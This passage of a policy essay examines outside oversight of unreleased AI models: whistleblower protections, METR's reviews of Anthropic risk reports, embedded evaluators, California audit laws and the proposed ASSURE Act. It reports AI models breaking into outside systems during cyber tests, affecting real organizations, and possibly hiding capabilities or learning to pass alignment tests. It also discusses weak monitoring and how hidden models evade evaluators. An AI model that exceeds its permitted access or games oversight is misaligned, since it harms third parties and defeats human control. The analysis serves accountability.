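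The Institute for Law & AI warns that developers can probably identify people in this way, and that SB 53 does not explicitly stop them from trying. A vaguer report would be safer for the source but give officials less to investigate.

Some insiders prefer to tell journalists, as many of Mills's unnamed sources did when they described unreleased models in November 2026. But SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosures, even in an emergency, so people who speak to the press depend mainly on the journalist to keep their names secret.

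Secrecy agreements can also keep people quiet. In 2024, Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in vested OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher, told a U.S. Senate hearing that the agreement also prohibited people from revealing they had signed it.

San Francisco Public Press notes that SB 53 does not mention companies taking back shares. However, the law forbids contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports, and it forbids retaliation for making them. A threat to take someone's shares could violate either ban. It is less clear whether these bans help former employees, whom Grassley's bill would expressly protect.

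Share ownership can discourage employees from reporting even when nobody threatens them. An employee whose savings are mostly in company shares may lose a lot of money if a disclosure delays a product or leads to an investigation. Anthropic's stock market listing may reduce this pressure, because staff who can sell their shares no longer have to keep their savings in the company.

Regulators could make reporting safer by asking every large developer for the same dated access logs and test records each quarter. If they requested L-8's records only after a tip, Larkspur would know that somebody had talked. Routine requests would let officials follow up on the tip without exposing the source.

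## Outside examination of unreleased models

An outside examiner could ask for the same access logs and test records that an employee might risk a career to reveal. So far, developers have mostly decided which examiners to admit and what to show them. The examinations of the past year or so differ mainly in how much the examiner saw:

| What the examiner sees | Who chooses the evidence | Does the model exist? | Was it assessed on time? | Is the assessment accurate? |
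|---|---|---|---|---|
| A published risk report | The developer | Only if the developer mentions it | Only if the developer gives dates | Readers can find weak reasoning, but not false data |
| Unredacted documents and staff interviews | Mostly the developer, though the examiner can ask for more | Only if a document or a member of staff mentions it | Yes, with dated records | Partly |
| The model itself | The developer picks the model and the examiner picks the tests | Only for the model on offer | No | Partly, for that version |
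| The company's daily work | The examiner, within limits set by the developer | Perhaps | Usually | Better than the others, but still uncertain |

### What a published report reveals

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August describes the dangers of the company's models as of July 15. It explains how it covers unreleased models and how Anthropic reviews a model before staff use it, and it discusses the internal-only Model 2 alongside Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, from very low to low.

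The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* drew attention to a disclosure about the filters Anthropic uses to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms that Anthropic uses to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had around 133 million exchanges with its models on those platforms during that period. According to thezvi, the report also covers a case in which unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources.

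These admissions are good evidence that Anthropic is willing to publish embarrassing facts. But the public learned of the missing filters four months after Anthropic fixed the problem, and readers cannot tell what else the company found and left out.

Public information about internal use at other large developers is patchier. OpenAI has disclosed a good deal about its internal-only models, but mostly after they had broken into Hugging Face. Meta disclosed breakouts by its own models a few days later. The best source covering several of these developers is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of misalignment risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that none of the four had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. The pilot covered only February 16 to March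 16, so it does not replace regular reporting.

### Unredacted documents and staff interviews

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on both the redacted and unredacted drafts, other internal materials, written answers and staff interviews. Anthropic had argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, and that this conclusion would also apply to future models within a stated scope. A developer could extend such a conclusion to an unreleased model without writing a new report, so an examiner needs to check which models the developer thinks it covers.

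In a similar review of Claude Opus 4.6 in March, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. An examiner who can ask questions relies less on what the company chose to write down, but has to know enough to ask the right questions.

In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR thought the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate. The company had relied partly on a small staff survey, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had emerged since Opus 4.6's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field.

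For an internal-only model, there would be no public experience to compensate for a weak report. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) also did not cover Anthropic's most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the company's staff had been using since February. According to a footnote in the updated version of the review, Anthropic's report did not apply to that model either.

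### METR's October review

METR's October review is the clearest test of what an outsider can learn from a developer's unredacted report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. They call the review relatively lightweight.

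Anthropic supported this claim with eight smaller ones. It argued that its models were unlikely to be hiding strong capabilities, and that it was very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment affecting a model's behavior in all situations. It thought its safeguards were "likely" to prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that it knew about or that appeared only in some situations, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from severe misalignment that affected all situations and that it had missed. Its case therefore depends heavily on such misalignment being very unlikely.

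The reviewers relied only on the internal version of the risk report, so they could check whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from its evidence, but not whether that evidence matched the original records. The internal version included some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

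METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Limited capability is a sensible reason for confidence in a particular model, since a model that cannot carry out a catastrophic plan is fairly safe whatever it is trying to do. But this reason gets weaker as models improve, and METR published its review 97 days after the risk report's coverage date.

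METR nevertheless called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This is a serious problem because a reassuring result is weak evidence of safety if a dangerous model would probably produce it too. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Larkspur's internal model L-7 is misaligned. If a safe model would pass Larkspur's tests 95% of the time and a misaligned one 80% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment only to about 8.6%. If a misaligned model would pass only 20% of the time, a pass lowers it to about 2.3%.

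The review covered at least one internal-only model, because the section METR examined was mostly about Mythos 5 and Model 2. However, METR had to judge Model 2 from Anthropic's account of it. The review also could not cover models that Anthropic developed after July, such as the internal model from September in Kaplan's charts.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments and did not change its conclusions. Anthropic deserves credit for this, but outsiders might never hear about a review that a developer vetoed.

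### Testing the model

An examiner with access to the model can look for problems that the developer missed. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days to test it and read its reasoning. METR ran a few tests of its own, including one of open-ended research and another in which the model tries to speed up the training of a small language model. But it based its preliminary assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR did this work unpaid. Anthropic could edit METR's summary, but METR approved the final text.

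Even a thorough test may not show how dangerous a model is inside the company. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's chief policy officer, pointed out at a conference that the software around a model can make a weaker model outperform a stronger one. If Larkspur gave an examiner L-7 without the tools its own staff use, the examiner could easily underestimate what the model can do. Testing would also not show when staff had started using the model.

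Government evaluators have found serious problems this way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos 5's hacking skills with its usual safeguards turned off. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given it internet access, and in nine of 43 runs its actions went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. AISI published an incident report on August 4, but Anthropic had already announced Mythos 5 in June, so this case does not establish that AISI tests models that developers intend to keep for themselves.

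In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily agreed to give a US government testing body, the predecessor of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after public release. Those terms do not clearly cover a model that will never be released. The British government set up its own testing body, AISI, without a legal power to demand access. Under these arrangements, either body could test an internal-only model only if the developer invited it. The EU's AI Office has legal powers to examine models, although these may not extend to unreleased ones.

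### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier developer to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training processes as well as its finished models.

Anthropic began doing this with METR the following month, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It is also working with the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Other companies may follow, because those that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to partner with independent auditors or evaluators.

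Six METR employees now have Anthropic equipment, space in its offices, and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require redactions within certain categories of sensitive information, but it decides what falls into them.

The first results included a disagreement with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated research was low in July, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR had seen the private version of the risk report and extensive other data. A regulator would want this sort of judgment, because a developer has an interest in deciding that its model falls just short of a warning level.

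Readers cannot fully check METR's judgment, though. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. Some of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion from it.

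Outside examination can also help before the examiner reads anything. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, while collecting transcripts for METR in August, the company discovered a set the search had missed and found a fourth incident. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had caused it in January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

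METR's work at Anthropic has also included tests of the company's internal monitoring.

### California's laws on auditors

On September 9, 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws meant to supply independent examiners. According to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organizations that can assess AI systems and models. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

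SB 813 changed as it moved through the Legislature. In the heading of its analysis for a July hearing, *SB 813* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes it as a bill about a California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission. The State Senate had already passed it by 31 votes to 7.

California's laws regulate auditors and assessors, but as of November the state still did not require frontier developers to hire one, so a developer that did not want its internal models examined could choose not to hire anyone. StateScoop's phrase "new audit requirements" could mislead readers on this point. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CIO Dive that the framework could help businesses that need an assessor learn their options.

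The laws could matter much more if California later requires audits, or if developers choose auditors from the registry to meet Illinois' audit requirement. Common standards would also address another of Solaiman's complaints, that inconsistent methods make evaluators' results hard to compare. But a registered auditor might lack the skills to examine a frontier model, because AI auditing also includes much simpler work, such as checking hiring software for bias.

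### What the ASSURE Act would change

The ASSURE Act (AB 1) would make examination compulsory for the largest developers. Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan introduced the bill on December 7, 2026, with the advocacy groups Secure AI Project and Encode AI as co-sponsors. Her summary, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), describes several changes that bear directly on internal models:

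| | SB 53 now | Under the ASSURE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Which companies have the heaviest duties | Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Those that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development |
| Assessment before internal use | Only if the developer's framework promises it | Required |
| Outside examiners | None required | Embedded evaluators assigned by the state |
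| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | 24 hours, or one hour if there is an imminent risk to life |
| Power to intervene | The attorney general can sue | Cal OES could also issue emergency orders |

The new spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing. SB 53's revenue test exempts such a laboratory from the strictest duties. The bill could still leave a gap if it counts only models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

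Requiring an assessment before internal use would stop developers from committing to few assessments and then doing only those. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI has accused Anthropic of writing a separate framework for legal compliance that has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei replied that the company needs flexibility, according to the summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Flexibility is useful when models and tests change quickly, but it leaves an outside examiner with few firm promises to check.

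An assessment made before internal use can still be wrong, as Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview partly was. Keeping the evaluators on would help, because they could see what happened after staff started working with the model.

If the ASSURE Act's 24-hour deadline had applied to the Hugging Face breach, counting from when OpenAI linked its models to the attack, the company would have had to report by July 21, the day it told the public anyway. The main benefit would have been the bill's wider definition of an incident, which would have given OpenAI a clear duty to report.

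Cal OES could use an emergency order to contain an incident or to make a developer disclose relevant information. Such an order could be powerful in a case like the Hugging Face breach, but it would be less useful for a dangerous model that had not yet caused an incident. Officials would also need to know about the model before they could issue an order.

The Legislature has not voted on the bill. California laws normally take effect on January 1 of the year after they pass, so the bill is unlikely to apply before 2028 unless legislators pass it as an urgency measure.

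### How far the nuclear comparison goes

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations its own inspectors at every nuclear power plant. The operator has to give them office space and let them go wherever its own employees can. That sounds much like the arrangement at Anthropic, but the inspectors have far more authority behind them:

| | NRC resident inspectors | METR's staff at Anthropic | Evaluators under the ASSURE Act |
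|---|---|---|---|
| Who sends them | The regulator | METR, by agreement with Anthropic | The state |
| Can the company refuse them? | Not if it wants to keep its license | Yes | No, if it is a large frontier developer |
| Who can order the company to stop? | The NRC | Nobody under the agreement | Cal OES, in an emergency |
| How they learn what to inspect | Every reactor needs a license | From Anthropic's staff and internal tools | From the developer, unless the law requires a list of models |

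The license is the most important difference. A company cannot legally build or run a power reactor without a license from the NRC, and a reactor would be very hard to hide. A developer does not need a license for a language model and can copy its files in hours. An evaluator at an AI company would therefore need to look for secret models, a task that resident inspectors do not have at nuclear plants.

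Nuclear inspectors also know much better what they are looking for. They can compare a pump's pressure or a pipe's thickness with an established limit, but no such limit exists for the risk that a model will deceive its developer. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies rarely make standardized claims that anyone could clearly prove false, and training may simply teach a model to do well on alignment tests.

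Her objection applies most strongly to questions about accuracy. An evaluator doesn't need a mature science of misalignment to compare the date of a test with the date staff gained access. It would make sense to start with such duties and to treat evaluators' opinions on overall risk as informed judgments rather than certificates of safety.

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators with bank examiners, who often work inside large banks. This is a closer match, because a bank's risks are also largely hidden from outsiders and change every day. But bank examiners work for the government, and a bank cannot dismiss them if it dislikes their conclusions.

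### Objections to letting examiners in

Developers may worry that examiners will leak trade secrets or copy a model. Keeping the work on company premises and equipment, as Anthropic does, reduces this risk. Testing elsewhere also adds another place where a dangerous model, running without its usual safeguards, can escape. Mythos 5 affected real people and organizations while AISI was testing it, and the four incidents that Anthropic investigated occurred in tests built by an outside partner, which mistakenly left the models connected to the internet. AISI has since stopped giving models internet access as standard in these tests. A developer could also let examiners watch a risky test in its own facilities, but the examiners would have to trust the developer to run it properly.

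Finding enough qualified people would also be difficult. Placing six evaluators at each of five developers would take 30 experts, nearly as many as the AI Office's whole evaluation unit had when the Office's powers took effect. Most of the people who understand frontier training work for the developers, which can pay them very well. The state could make better use of a small group of specialists by moving them between companies and leaving routine checks of dates and logs to ordinary auditors. The specialists would still need help from the developers' engineers to understand unfamiliar systems.

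In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, arguing that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, and that the two organizations are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a company would normally have a conflict of interest in auditing it.

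METR's record is the best evidence against the suggestion that it will say whatever Anthropic wants. In 2026 it twice described the evidence in Anthropic's risk reports as inadequate, and it suggested that the company's models may have crossed a warning threshold. Anthropic also says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. Neither point resolves the objection about authority, because a critical review matters less if the company can ignore it and then end the arrangement.

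State-assigned evaluators would be harder for a company to remove or reward, though they could still hope for a job there. The Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53 illustrates how small this field is. Ziosi and colleagues' list of authors and advisers shows that one contributor has since moved to Anthropic and another to OpenAI. These moves are not improper, and people with experience on both sides can be very useful, but California might want a waiting period before evaluators can join a company they have examined.

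Examination also takes time. METR's main findings on Anthropic's models as of July 15 appeared on October 20 and November 5. If Larkspur had to wait three months for an outside review before its staff could use each new model, it would lose much of the model's benefit, while rivals in other states or countries might carry on. Embedded evaluators reduce the delay because they can follow a model during training. The law could also require Larkspur to finish its own assessment before staff use the model, and let the evaluators check that assessment afterwards. That would leave some risk in the first days, but it would be much easier to justify than stopping work every time a developer updated a model.

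### Finding a model that nobody mentioned

Suppose the state assigns an evaluator to Larkspur, and Larkspur's managers tell her about L-6 and L-7 but not L-8. If she has the same access as Larkspur's risk assessment team, and nobody has told that team about L-8 either, she may never come across it.

She would have a better chance with access to the system that assigns work to Larkspur's chips. If L-8 runs 2% of the jobs and she checks 50 jobs at random, she has a 64% chance of finding L-8 at least once (1 - 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64). With 150 jobs, the chance rises to 95%. She should identify each job's model from the model files it loaded, since an engineer could label an L-8 job "L-7" by mistake or on instruction.

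This works only if the list of jobs is complete. Larkspur could run L-8 on a separate, unlisted cluster. To find it, an evaluator would have to compare the company's chip purchases, cloud bills and electricity use with the computing power it had declared. Anthropic was trying to find every relevant test and still missed transcripts because it searched the wrong set at first, so an evaluator at a less cooperative company should expect larger gaps.

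Employees might be more helpful than any log. If 40 people at Larkspur know about L-8, one of them may mention it to an evaluator who eats lunch in the same building. That employee might have little legal protection now, because SB 53 does not list outside evaluators among the people who can receive a protected report. Legislators could use the ASSURE Act to add state-assigned evaluators to that list.

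An evaluator with these records and helpful colleagues would probably find a model that Larkspur had forgotten to mention. She would have much more trouble finding one that a few managers were hiding on chips rented in another company's name. In that case, the cloud provider might be the only outsider with any sign that L-8 existed.
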